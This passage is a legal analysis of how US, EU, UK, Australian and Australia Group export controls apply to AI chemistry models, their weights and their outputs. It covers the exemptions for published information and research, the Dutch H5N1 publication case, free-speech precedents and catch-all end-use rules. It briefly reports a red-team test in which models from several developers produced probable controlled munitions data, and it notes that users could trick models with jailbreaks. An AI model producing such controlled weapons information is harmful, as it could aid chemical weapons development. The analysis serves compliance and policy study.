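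Rozenshtein is more cautious and says only that the definition "arguably sweeps in outputs", but the textual argument for including them is strong. An exemption for machine-written information would also be easy to abuse, since a company could have a model rewrite a controlled manual and send the new version abroad without a licence. Most of the uncertainty is about how the other conditions apply, particularly whether the information is necessary for a listed item.

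Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, apply the same reasoning to toxins and pathogens. Their examples include a production protocol for ricin, a toxin that is also on CWC Schedule 1. They point out that a model trained entirely on public data can combine information in ways that no single source does, and the combination may be controlled even though the individual pieces were not. Separately, a model's reply to one user does not obviously count as published. Bloomfield and colleagues are mainly concerned with safety testing, and say that evaluations of chemical risks raise similar export control problems.

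The Law Reform Institute, an American legal research organisation, tested whether AI models produce controlled information. Its staff worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under the munitions rules. They asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of the US Munitions List and assessed whether the answers would probably qualify as controlled technical data. According to Just Security, every model produced such information in at least one category.

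The testers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), so more determined users would probably have obtained more. The institute intended the test as a proof of concept and did not measure how often the models gave controlled answers. Nobody built any of the items to check whether the information was correct. The institute also withheld the categories it tested, to avoid helping readers evade the rules, so the result may not apply to chemical agents. "Would probably qualify" was the team's judgement, not an official ruling. Khawam and Schnabel both lead the institute, so their article with Bloomfield is not independent confirmation.

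The missing accuracy checks also matter legally. It is difficult to call a production method that does not work "peculiarly responsible" for making anything. The standard may be lower for design information, because development includes design concepts and design research, and many concepts fail. An unverified molecule could therefore count as development technology even though an unverified manufacturing method would not count as production technology. None of the definitions sets a minimum level of accuracy, so an exporter would take a considerable risk by relying on the model being wrong.

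### Who exports an output

The person responsible for an export must apply for the licence. Under the EAR, as Just Security explains, this is whoever in the United States can decide on and control the transfer abroad. In Case C, that is the company that sends the file to its foreign partner. The company is responsible even if it used another firm's model, because the model's developer had no part in deciding to send the results abroad.

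Responsibility is less clear when a foreign user receives an answer directly from a model. Just Security considers the user to be the recipient rather than the exporter, and says the most defensible candidate for exporter is the company that developed and deployed the system, since it decides who has access and what safeguards to install. The company could still be liable if a user tricked the model into giving a controlled answer, because civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent. This assumes that supplying the answer is an export, which is a separate issue for hosted services.

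The article limits its conclusion to models whose developer also deploys them and keeps the weights private. Chemistry software often has a longer supply chain. A software firm may license a general model from one company, add its own toxicity predictor and sell the combined service to chemists. If the firm chooses the customers and runs the service, it is the stronger candidate for exporter, since the original developer may not know what the service is for. Bloomfield and colleagues leave both possibilities open by referring to the "developer or deployer" as responsible. Companies in such a chain would be safest if their contract specified who will screen customers and apply for licences, although a contract cannot bind BIS.

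US law treats showing controlled information to a foreign colleague as an export to that colleague's country, even when both people are in the same US office. This is known as a deemed export. A chemist who generates a production method for a listed precursor may need a licence to discuss it with a visiting researcher, depending on the researcher's nationality.

### Chemical families and single chemicals

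Under Case C's assumptions, none of the generated compounds was on a CWC schedule or an AG list. This is harder to check than it sounds because the lists describe chemicals in two different ways.

Some entries in the CWC schedules define families of chemicals by describing a common core and the groups of atoms that may be attached to it, often with a range of permitted sizes. Any molecule that fits the description is covered, even if it has no name and no chemist has ever made it. Category XIV of the US Munitions List, *Toxicological Agents, Including Chemical Agents, Biological Agents, and Associated Equipment*, uses the same method. It defines families of nerve agents and names well-known members only as examples, such as sarin and soman, which belong to the same family.

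The Australia Group's precursor list names single chemicals, each with its Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) number, which identifies the substance. Seventeen of the entries are very close relatives, but the list gives each its own entry instead of defining them as a group, so a relative without an entry is not on the list. A technical note from the Australia Group extends each entry to other forms with the same structural formula, such as hydrates, versions containing different isotopes, and stereoisomers (the same atoms and bonds arranged differently in space), but not to a molecule with an extra carbon atom.

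Family definitions suit generated molecules much better, because a model can propose thousands of structures with no name or CAS number, and a search by name or number would miss them all. The sender needs software that checks each structure against the family definitions, or a chemist who can do it by hand. Without that check, the company in Case C cannot honestly say that its file contains no scheduled chemicals.

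Controlling chemicals by family also has drawbacks. A broad definition can include many harmless compounds, and exporters may struggle to tell what it covers. A list of single chemicals is easier for companies and customs officers to use, especially when the item is a labelled drum.

### Case C under the lists

If the company checks the file and finds that one design belongs to a nerve-agent family on Schedule 1, that chemical is a listed product even though it exists only on a computer. The United States controls most nerve agents under its munitions rules, so the question is whether the structure and its toxicity score are information required for the design or development of the agent.

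The file probably contains controlled technical data, because a model has ranked its structures by predicted toxicity. The hard part for a weapons designer is knowing which members of the family are worth making, and the ranking gives the partner a shortlist. The company could argue that the family definition is public and that any competent chemist could draw more members. That is a reasonable defence for a bare structure, but it is less persuasive for a ranked one. The score is only a prediction, which weakens the case for control but does not defeat it, because development begins with untested designs. The company should obtain a licence or an official ruling before sending that entry.

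One scheduled design in a file does not necessarily make the several thousand other designs controlled. The US test applies to the required portion of the technology, so the company could remove the scheduled design and assess the rest of the file separately.

The second possibility is a design that appears on no list but comes with a proposed synthesis route, unlike the original Case C file, which had no instructions. Suppose the route begins with a precursor on the AG list, which the partner would have to buy. A supplier in an AG country would need a licence to export the precursor. Entry 1E001 does not cover the instructions for turning the precursor into something else, because they are not instructions for developing or producing the precursor, and "use" does not include consuming a chemical in a reaction.

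A synthesis route to an unlisted molecule is probably not controlled just because it mentions a listed precursor as an ingredient. The Australia Group's control applies only to technology that is necessary for the development, production or use of a product, and the product of this route is the unlisted molecule. An official could still argue that the route is "directly associated with" the listed precursor, as it is in the everyday sense of the phrase.

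The result changes if the route also includes steps for making the precursor. Those steps are production information for a listed chemical and fall under 1E001 unless an exemption applies. A retrosynthesis tool could easily add them, because it may continue back to simpler starting materials if the user tells it that the precursor is unavailable. Many of these steps will be in textbooks, and the exemption for published information may then apply. An unpublished improvement is much more likely to need a licence.

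In the last case, the original Case C, the designs belong to no listed family and come without routes. The list-based technology controls do not apply to this file, even if some of the molecules would be more toxic than VX. The official's best argument for control would be that Section III mentions chemical warfare agents generally, and the AG's equipment list does not define that term. But this would require a very broad reading of the term, under which a molecule counts as a warfare agent because a computer predicts that it is poisonous, even though nobody has made it or planned to use it as a weapon.

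A note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of technology also makes it difficult for the official to argue that a design derived from VX is information about VX. Under the note, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and the technology for the modified design is technology for the new item. A variant of VX that falls outside every listed family is therefore a new, unlisted product, and its structure is also unlisted for licensing purposes. The company needs no list-based licence to send the file, but it would still have to consider what it knows about its partner's plans.

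## Published information, basic research and open-source models

Information that fits a control list entry usually falls outside export controls once anyone can obtain it. The Australia Group, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all exempt published information and some research. These exemptions matter for chemistry models because academic groups often post their code, data and trained weights on public websites.

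Most chemistry models are not controlled, so exporting them requires no exemption. The exemptions matter mainly for the few that might be controlled, such as a model trained on a precursor manufacturer's plant records or fine-tuned on data about a family of nerve agents.

### The Australia Group's two exemptions

The Australia Group treats technology or software as "in the public domain" if it has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a textbook qualifies. A manual that a company supplies under a confidentiality agreement does not qualify, because the agreement limits recipients' freedom to share it.

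The definition does not require that the material be available to the public. Read literally, it would cover a file emailed to one person with no conditions attached. A licensing officer would be right to reject that reading, because it would let any exporter avoid the controls by leaving the confidentiality notice off a manual.

The second exemption is for "basic scientific research", which the AG defines as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, whether or not it is published. A study of why certain molecules bind to cholinesterase could qualify even if unpublished. A project to generate better painkillers probably would not, even if published in full, because its aim is practical. Papers on generative chemistry models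 usually advertise a practical use, which will often make this exemption hard to rely on.

The public-domain and basic-research exemptions both apply to technology, but only the public-domain exemption applies to software. A program written for basic research is therefore not exempt until its author releases it publicly. If the Australia Group ever listed molecule-design tools, unreleased model weights from basic research could be exempt only if they counted as technology rather than software.

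The European Union uses the same two exemptions for technology. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes them under the EU's 2009 regulation, and its 2021 replacement kept them. The United Kingdom inherited the wording when it left the EU.

### The American exemptions

The American rules start from a similar idea but are much more detailed. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, unclassified technology or software counts as "published", which takes it outside the EAR, once the public can obtain it and recipients are free to pass it on. The examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites.

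The definition also covers some material that is not yet public. An author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers or conference organisers abroad, provided the author intends to make it public if it is accepted. The same applies to material sent to researchers conducting fundamental research.

Technology and software that come out of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. This separate exemption is set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.

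BIS's test for fundamental research differs from the AG's test for basic scientific research. Under the BIS test, researchers must be free to publish and intend to do so, but the work can have a practical aim. The painkiller project would probably fail the AG's test and pass BIS's. The unpublished cholinesterase study would probably pass the AG's test but would fail BIS's if its author had decided to keep it private.

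The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally proposed to limit the research exemption to technology. Thirty-two commenters objected, and some argued that researchers may write their findings in code as well as in ordinary language. BIS agreed and added software in the final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Under US law, whether model weights are software or technology therefore makes no difference to the exemptions for research and published information.

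Restrictions on publication can remove the research exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) explained, in answers to exporters' questions about the new rule, that a sponsor may review a paper to protect a patent or remove confidential information it supplied without ending the exemption. If the sponsor can also keep the results as trade secrets, the research no longer qualifies. A chemistry department with pharmaceutical funding would need to check its contract for such a right before sending unpublished model weights abroad.

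Under the same answers, material that a researcher leaves out of a paper because of security concerns becomes subject to the EAR, while the rest of the paper stays exempt. Suppose a team publishes a paper about a toxicity generator but withholds the weights because it considers them dangerous. The team can send the paper anywhere, but must check the licensing rules before sending the weights to a colleague abroad. The decision to withhold is not retroactive, so it creates no violation for copies the team had already sent.

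Material taught in a university's catalogue courses is also not subject to the American EAR, even if the lecturer discusses unpublished laboratory results and some students are foreign. A software company's private training course would probably not qualify. Information in a patent or published patent application is exempt too, including many synthesis routes that pharmaceutical companies have had to disclose.

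### Code, weights, data and supplementary files

A chemistry paper may come with several files, and each needs to be assessed separately. The table applies to files that would otherwise be controlled.

| File | In the public domain (AG, EU, UK) | Basic scientific research (AG, EU, UK) | Published (US) | Fundamental research (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, once public | No, if it is software | Yes, except some encryption code and firearm files | Yes, if the authors intend to publish it |
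| Weights | Yes, once public | Only if they are technology and the work had no practical aim | Yes, once public or submitted for publication | Yes, if the authors intend to publish them |
| Training data | Only the public part | Only data from qualifying research | Yes, once public or submitted for publication | Data the research produced, if the authors intend to publish them |
| Supplementary files | Yes, once the journal posts them | Depends on the contents | Yes, from submission | Yes, unless the authors hold them back |

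Publishing a paper does not make all the underlying material public. If an article describes a model's architecture and accuracy but the weights stay on a university server, the weights are unpublished. A supplementary file is also unpublished if the journal's editors have seen it but the authors have decided never to release it.

Training data from different sources can have different legal status. Public toxicity measurements stay public when a researcher adds them to a larger dataset, but storing a company's confidential reaction records with them does not make those records public. The American research exemption does not cover controlled technology that someone lends to researchers for their work. If a company lends its records to a university and allows it to publish them freely, the EAR do not apply to the loan. If the company can forbid publication, it has to consider whether it needs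 a licence to share the records with foreign members of the research team.

Training a model on public data does not make the model public. A company can train a model entirely on open databases without publishing the weights.

### Gated downloads and restrictive licences

Many developers require users to create an account, describe a project, accept a licence or wait for approval before downloading. These requirements have different legal effects because the definitions refer to restrictions on *further* dissemination.

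Requiring a free account that anyone can open should not prevent a model from counting as published in the United States. Under the EAR, material available by subscription to anyone can count as published, and so can material in public libraries that BIS allows to control entry for physical security. The case is weaker if the developer reviews every application. BIS allows conference organisers to choose attendees for their scientific competence, as long as all technically qualified people are eligible and attendees may take notes. A developer could argue by analogy that a download open to all qualified chemists is public. But the conference rule concerns events with limited seating, and BIS has not extended it to downloads.

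Model weights do not count as published under the US definition, or as in the public domain under the AG definition, if the terms of release forbid recipients to pass them on. Such a term restricts further dissemination, however many people the developer approves.

Open models are harder to classify when their licences bar certain uses, such as developing weapons. Such a term leaves users free to share the model, so the model should still count as published. BIS has also confirmed that copyright and ordinary property rights in the physical medium are not restrictions for this purpose. However, many of these licences also require anyone who shares the model to impose the same terms on the next user, which an official could call a condition on further dissemination. The developer has the better argument, since many ordinary open-source licences also require users to pass on their terms, but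 neither the AG nor the American definition settles the point.

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (Urbina et al., 2022), which reported the toxicity experiment, recommends releasing code and data only on request. Under these rules, files released that way are more likely to remain subject to export controls than files that a less careful developer posts for everyone. The burden may be small in practice, because an unpublished file that matches no control-list entry is classified as EAR99 and seldom needs a licence.

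### Answers generated for one user

Just Security argues that a model's answer does not count as published, even if the model is available to everyone, because the system creates the answer for a specific recipient and does not distribute it to an unlimited audience. The answer may also contain information that is not in any public source.

If a model's answer only repeats a synthesis from a public textbook, the exemption for published information still applies, because the information was already available without restriction. To confirm this, the provider would have to compare the answer with the literature, which would be a lot of work for a retrosynthesis tool that returns thousands of routes a day.

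The same reasoning applies to open models. A chemist in Ohio might download public weights, generate an improved production method for a listed precursor and email it to a customer abroad. Publication of the weights does not exempt the email, because the method itself is unpublished. If a chemist abroad runs the same weights on a local computer, there is no new export from the United States, because the output is generated outside the country. The file of generated structures in Case C is also unpublished when the company sends it to a single partner, so the company could not rely on the exemption for published information if one of the structures turned out to be a scheduled chemical.

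*Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, suggests that the exemption for published material could help Anthropic challenge the licence requirement that the Commerce Department imposed on two of the company's models in June 2026. The argument seems weak for the weights themselves, because the public could use the models but could not obtain or share the weights.

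### Whether publishing itself needs a licence

The definitions exempt information once it has been made available, but someone must first upload it or send it to a publisher. If that step is an export of controlled technology, a government could require a licence for it.

BIS guidance states that the EAR does not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". In its example, a scientist sends a foreign journal a paper on technology that would otherwise need a licence for every country except Canada, and needs no licence to submit or publish it. The same principle should cover a researcher who uploads model weights to a public website.

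The AG's definition does not address this step, and the Dutch government took the opposite view in 2012. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had led a team that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The team wanted to publish the method in *Science*, an American journal. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended removing some details. The board approved a revised version in March 2012, although a third of its members still objected.

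The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the manuscript outside the EU. Highly pathogenic H5 viruses were on the EU's control list, so the government treated the method as technology for a listed item. Enemark describes this as the first time a European country had required a researcher to get an export permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. According to a Dutch presentation published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the government regarded an export licence as the only instrument available to it.

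Fouchier applied for the export licence under protest. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* reported on 27 April 2012 that the government had granted it. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine equivalent to $102,000 if he had published without one.

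The research exemption was central to the dispute. Fouchier said the work was fundamental research, but at other times he said its purpose was to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Koos van der Bruggen, a biosecurity researcher who discussed the case with The Trench, thought this was not very coherent. Chemists would face the same difficulty if they called a model basic research after promising new medicines in a grant application, because an official could cite the application as evidence of a practical aim.

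Erasmus went to court even though it had the licence. In September 2013 the district court ruled for the government, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would need a permit in future. The Amsterdam appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015, on 15 July according to The Trench or 22 June according to the presentation published by UNODA.

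The appeal court annulled the lower court's ruling without deciding whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. It held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Erasmus had already received what it asked for. Van der Bruggen said most people involved still assumed that the licence requirement applied. He thought that a researcher who wanted a ruling would have to sue either before applying for a licence or after being refused one. The Dutch government believed that the proceedings had vindicated its approach, although they left no standing judgment on the main issue.

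The case concerned a virus, but the EU's exemptions apply equally to technology for chemicals. A Dutch chemist with an unpublished, much better method for making a listed precursor could receive the same demand before sending the paper to an American journal. Sending it to a Dutch journal would not be an export. Van der Bruggen acknowledged that the article would still spread around the world within minutes or days, and said that neither court had addressed this.

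Enemark's main criticism is that the Dutch government could only refuse the licence or allow full publication. He proposes a third option, a permit to share sensitive findings with selected recipients. That might suit a method that a few laboratories need for defensive work. However, the findings would still count as unpublished under export controls, and Enemark admits that limited sharing would help the researchers' careers less than full publication.

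Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 generally requires a person to get approval before publishing technology from the munitions part of the national control list. Technology from the dual-use part can be published without approval, but the defence minister can prohibit a particular publication on grounds of security, defence or international relations. The AG's precursors and equipment are in the dual-use part, while chemical warfare agents are in the munitions part. An Australian researcher could therefore publish a model for producing a listed precursor unless the minister intervened, but would need approval first for a model that counted as munitions technology.

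Under the Australian approach, researchers know in advance which publications need permission, but they must still decide whether a model is technology for a listed item. *Australia's defense export control regime and critical technologies* (Sanders, 2024) reports that a government-commissioned review in 2018 found the wider legislation unfit for purpose, partly because it dealt poorly with technologies such as AI.

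### Encryption code and free speech

In the United States, a licence requirement for publication would also have to comply with the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption programs as munitions and later as dual-use items.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the government told him he needed a licence. A district court agreed with Bernstein that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit also ruled in his favour. The panel objected that officials had too much discretion and that applicants lacked adequate access to the courts. It did not extend its reasoning to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The ruling is not binding precedent,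 because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it.

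American rules still treat encryption differently from other published software. Under the eCFR text, published software in the main encryption entry stays subject to the EAR unless it meets additional conditions. These now chiefly require developers whose published source code uses non-standard cryptography to notify the government of its web address. According to BIS, encryption source code printed in a book is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form can be.

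The only other exception in the definition covers files that a computer-controlled machine or 3D printer can use directly to make certain firearms or their main parts. These files stay subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. The exception does not cover a recipe file that an automated reactor could use to make a listed precursor, although the two kinds of file are similar in some ways. BIS has shown that it can control particular kinds of published file, but it has not done so for chemistry.

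Mark and Scher (2025) apply these precedents to AI models in *Governing AI R&D*. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, since people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect weights, which they compare to object code, because nobody reads millions or billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks.

That comparison is persuasive for a commercial model, but less so for weights that accompany a scientific paper. Other chemists may need the weights to repeat the experiment or look for errors, and Mark and Scher stress that Bernstein's academic setting mattered. They support licensing for dangerous AI models, so they have an interest in finding that it would be lawful. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software is speech, and Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will give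 models strong protection.

If the weights are protected speech, a rule that requires permission before release is what American lawyers call a prior restraint. Courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a district court did stop a magazine from printing the supposed design of a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

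Licensing systems face a somewhat easier test. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Ordinary export licensing would struggle to meet at least the judicial review requirement, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action.

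The government's best reply is that it regulates what a file does, regardless of the ideas the file expresses. Courts have often accepted this argument for software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, although it agreed that code can be partly expressive. In another case, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the court refused to dismiss the prosecution. A toxicity-tuned generator is arguably closer to these programs than to a scientific article, because the recipient can run it without understanding how it works.

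A regulation aimed at software's function must serve an important government interest, and preventing chemical attacks clearly qualifies. To restrict a written synthesis route, which communicates information to a human reader, the government would probably have to meet the stricter test for rules based on content. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups. But that law concerned help given to particular organisations, whereas a licence requirement for publication would also apply to researchers who have no contact with terrorists. The case therefore supports controls on sending a model to a known terrorist group much better than controls on posting it publicly.

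American sanctions law separately bars controls on "informational materials", and a lawsuit filed in June 2026 invoked this limit against the order to Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the EAR have no such limit, so a chemist challenging a licence requirement under the EAR would have to rely mainly on the Constitution and on the published and research exemptions.

### Case B, emailed and posted

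In Case B as originally described, the researcher tuned the model for toxicity in general, and the technology entries probably do not cover such a model. The researcher therefore needs no list-based licence for either the email or the public release. The email could still need a licence because of what the researcher knows about the colleague's plans.

How a researcher releases a model matters if they tuned it towards a named nerve agent or its chemical family, and if officials accept that the weights are technology for that agent.

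Emailing the weights to one colleague would then probably need a licence in a country that follows the AG's wording, because the weights are not in the public domain and tuning a model to produce particular compounds looks too practical to be basic scientific research. In the United States, under the EAR, it depends on whether the researcher plans to publish. If the weights came from fundamental research and the researcher is free to publish them and intends to, they are not subject to the EAR, even though only one person has received them so far. If the researcher plans to keep them private because they are dangerous, they are subject to the EAR and the email may need a licence.

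However, a model tuned towards a nerve agent could also be technical data under the American munitions rules, which have a narrower public-domain exemption. Just Security notes that the exemption depends on specific channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and fundamental research at universities. In 2015 the State Department proposed to deny public-domain status to technical data released without government approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 30 comments opposing this provision, although the provision was not part of the bureau's own rule, and the State Department left it out of its 2016 rule. A researcher with a model that may be munitions data should ask the State Department before sending or posting it.

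Posting the weights for anyone to download and share takes them outside the EAR, and the upload itself needs no EAR licence. In the EU and the UK, the weights are in the public domain once released, but whether the upload needs a licence is open to dispute. A government that followed the Dutch approach could require one if the weights were listed technology. In Australia, the researcher would need approval to publish the weights if they fell under the munitions part of the control list.

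Under the EAR, a researcher may need a licence to send a file to one trusted colleague but not to publish it for everyone. Before the 2016 rule, one commenter told BIS that internet posting was a "loophole", because a site could be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the file to stay online. Another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS nevertheless confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. One reason to accept this result is that a licence requirement cannot retrieve information that anyone can copy. Another is that requiring a licence before publication would raise the free-speech problem. A researcher who posts a model to help a particular weapons programme could still violate the limits on assistance by US persons.

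Once the release counts as published, the EAR generally do not apply to later downloads and copies. The hosting site does not have to check where its users are, and another site can copy the weights without a licence. Even the short-lived American control on the weights of very large models, issued in January 2025, did not cover openly published weights. If the researcher later deletes the file, existing copies remain in circulation. Under BIS guidance, a decision to restrict publication is not retroactive, so officials have little basis for pursuing people who already have a copy.

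The rules are less clear about leaked models. A commenter told BIS that the definition of "published" does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws deal with such cases. If an employee posts a company's secret model, the company may have a claim for theft of trade secrets, and the employee may have broken export law if posting without authority does not count as publication. A stranger who downloads the model and sends it to another country is much harder to pursue, particularly if nothing on the website shows it was stolen.

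Private changes to a public model can bring part of it back under the controls. A company might download open weights, tune them on its confidential records for making a listed precursor and not publish the result. It may then need a licence to send the tuned version abroad, even though its customer can download the original from the same public website.

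## Controls that depend on end use rather than on a list

Chemistry programs, model weights and files of generated molecules that match no control-list entry can still need an export licence if the exporter knows that someone will use them for chemical weapons. These catch-all controls are especially important for chemistry software because the lists include so little of it.

### The American catch-all

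Section 744.4 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is the main American catch-all control for chemical weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary EAR99 program, if the exporter knows the item will help someone design, develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons. The rule applies to every destination, including close allies, and exporters cannot use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions that replace individual licences.

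The section also covers whole plants for making the precursors in ECCN 1C350, if the plant is in a country outside the Australia Group (AG) or such a country is building it. This provision does not require any link to weapons. For example, a vendor needs a licence to sell unlisted process-simulation software to a company in a non-AG country if it knows the company will use the software to design a phosphorus trichloride factory, even one that will supply only pesticide makers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added this provision.

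Officials consider each application individually and refuse it if the export would make a material contribution to chemical weapons. They look at the specific end use, the importing country's record on nonproliferation and any assurances against misuse, among other factors. The size of the contribution matters only at this stage, so an exporter who knows about a weapons use must apply for a licence even if the software would help only a little.

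### What counts as knowledge

Few customers would admit to a weapons programme, so the reach of these controls depends heavily on how the EAR define knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. The same definition applies to the phrases "reason to know" and "reason to believe".

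The standard has been in the EAR since 1996. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the American law against foreign bribery has used the same test since 1988, and in practice the test amounts to asking "What did you really think was happening?"

The exporter's knowledge has to concern how someone will use the item. Since the 2022 experiment, most vendors of generative chemistry models have probably known that their products could propose nerve agents. That does not make them aware of a high probability that a particular customer will use the model to develop a weapon.

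*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), advises exporters on how to apply the standard. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that an export may have an improper use, user or destination, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. If no red flags come to a company's attention, it can generally rely on what the customer says without having to verify it. If there are red flags, the company must ask about them. It can go ahead if the answers resolve its concerns. Otherwise, it should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application.

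The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so the company may still be liable if a junior support engineer receives a warning and does not pass it on.

Some of the red flags are of little use for software. Of the first twelve, which apply to exports generally, four concern delivery dates, freight forwarders, shipping routes or packaging, and a download involves none of these. A customer who declines installation and training may look suspicious when buying a reactor, but many software customers routinely decline both. The more relevant signs are that a customer will not describe the end use, has little business background, or wants the product without understanding it.

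BIS holds software vendors to this standard, as a recent case involving chip-design software shows. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS alleged that Cadence Design Systems had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, a restricted party. Cadence continued exporting to an associated entity after its own lawyers had identified the red flags. It admitted 61 EAR violations, and the combined civil and criminal penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million. The case concerned the customer's identity rather than its end use of the software, but the same definition of knowledge applies to both.

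### Is-informed letters

BIS can require a licence even if the exporter knows of no weapons use and is convinced that the customer is innocent. Under section 744.4, it can inform a company that a specific export, or any export of specified items to a certain customer, needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, chemical weapons. Exporters call this notice an is-informed letter.

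Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or authorise this notice. The official can give it orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also notify exporters generally by amending the EAR. An exporter whose shipment is already in transit must stop it until BIS grants a licence, according to the bureau's introduction to its end-use rules. A download will usually have finished before the notice arrives. Other parts of the EAR contain similar powers, and the Commerce Department relied partly on one of them in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

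A company that knows about a weapons use needs a licence even if BIS has not sent it a letter.

### The Australia Group, European and British versions

The AG's catch-all differs from the American one mainly when the exporter itself discovers a weapons use. An American exporter then needs a licence automatically, whereas under the AG's guidelines the exporter notifies the authorities, who decide whether to require one.

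Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation, makes the AG's approach binding on exporters of unlisted items. It covers more weapons-related activities than section 744.4, including the detection and identification of chemical weapons. On a literal reading, a European vendor that knew a foreign army wanted a toxicity predictor to help it recognise nerve agents would have to notify its government, but an American vendor with the same knowledge would not need a licence under section 744.4, because the army's purpose is defensive.

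Article 8 of the EU regulation covers technical assistance, such as training, repairs and advice, but only for items on the EU's control list, unless a member state has extended it to unlisted items. In a country that has not done so, a consultant could advise a foreign customer on an unlisted molecule-generating program without authorisation under Article 8, even if the consultant knew it was intended for weapons. The consultant could still be committing a crime under the national law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sending the customer a modified copy of the program would be an export, so Article 4 would apply.

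The UK has a similar end-use control but adds a suspicion test. An exporter needs a licence if it has grounds for suspecting that an item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that the item will not be used that way. EU member states may adopt a suspicion test in their own law.

| Rule | After a notice from the authorities | On the exporter's own information |
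|---|---|---|
| US, section 744.4 | Needs a licence | Needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability |
| AG guidelines | Needs a licence | Must notify the authorities if aware; they decide |
| EU, Article 4 | Needs a licence | Must notify the authorities if aware; national law may add a suspicion test |
| EU, Article 8 (assistance with listed items) | Needs a licence | Must notify the authorities if aware; national law may add a suspicion test |
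| UK end-use control | Needs a licence | Must notify the authorities if aware; needs a licence on suspicion unless enquiries resolve it |

The British test puts a greater burden on the exporter than the American one, because grounds for suspicion can fall well short of a high probability. The gap is narrower in practice, since an American company must also investigate a red flag before it proceeds.

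### Support by US persons

Section 744.4 applies only to items subject to the EAR, but section 744.6 restricts what "US persons" do, even when no controlled item is involved. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires a US person to have a licence to support the design, development or production of chemical weapons anywhere. Support includes "performing any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit such work. An American chemist who moves abroad and retrains a foreign-made generative model for a weapons programme would need a licence, even though no item has left the United States. BIS would refuse the licence if the work would make a material contribution to the programme.

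In 2021 BIS widened the rule by dropping the requirement that help be direct. Previously a US person needed a licence only for activities that would "directly assist" a weapons effort. The change matters for software support, where an engineer may fix a bug or explain a setting without working on any particular molecule.

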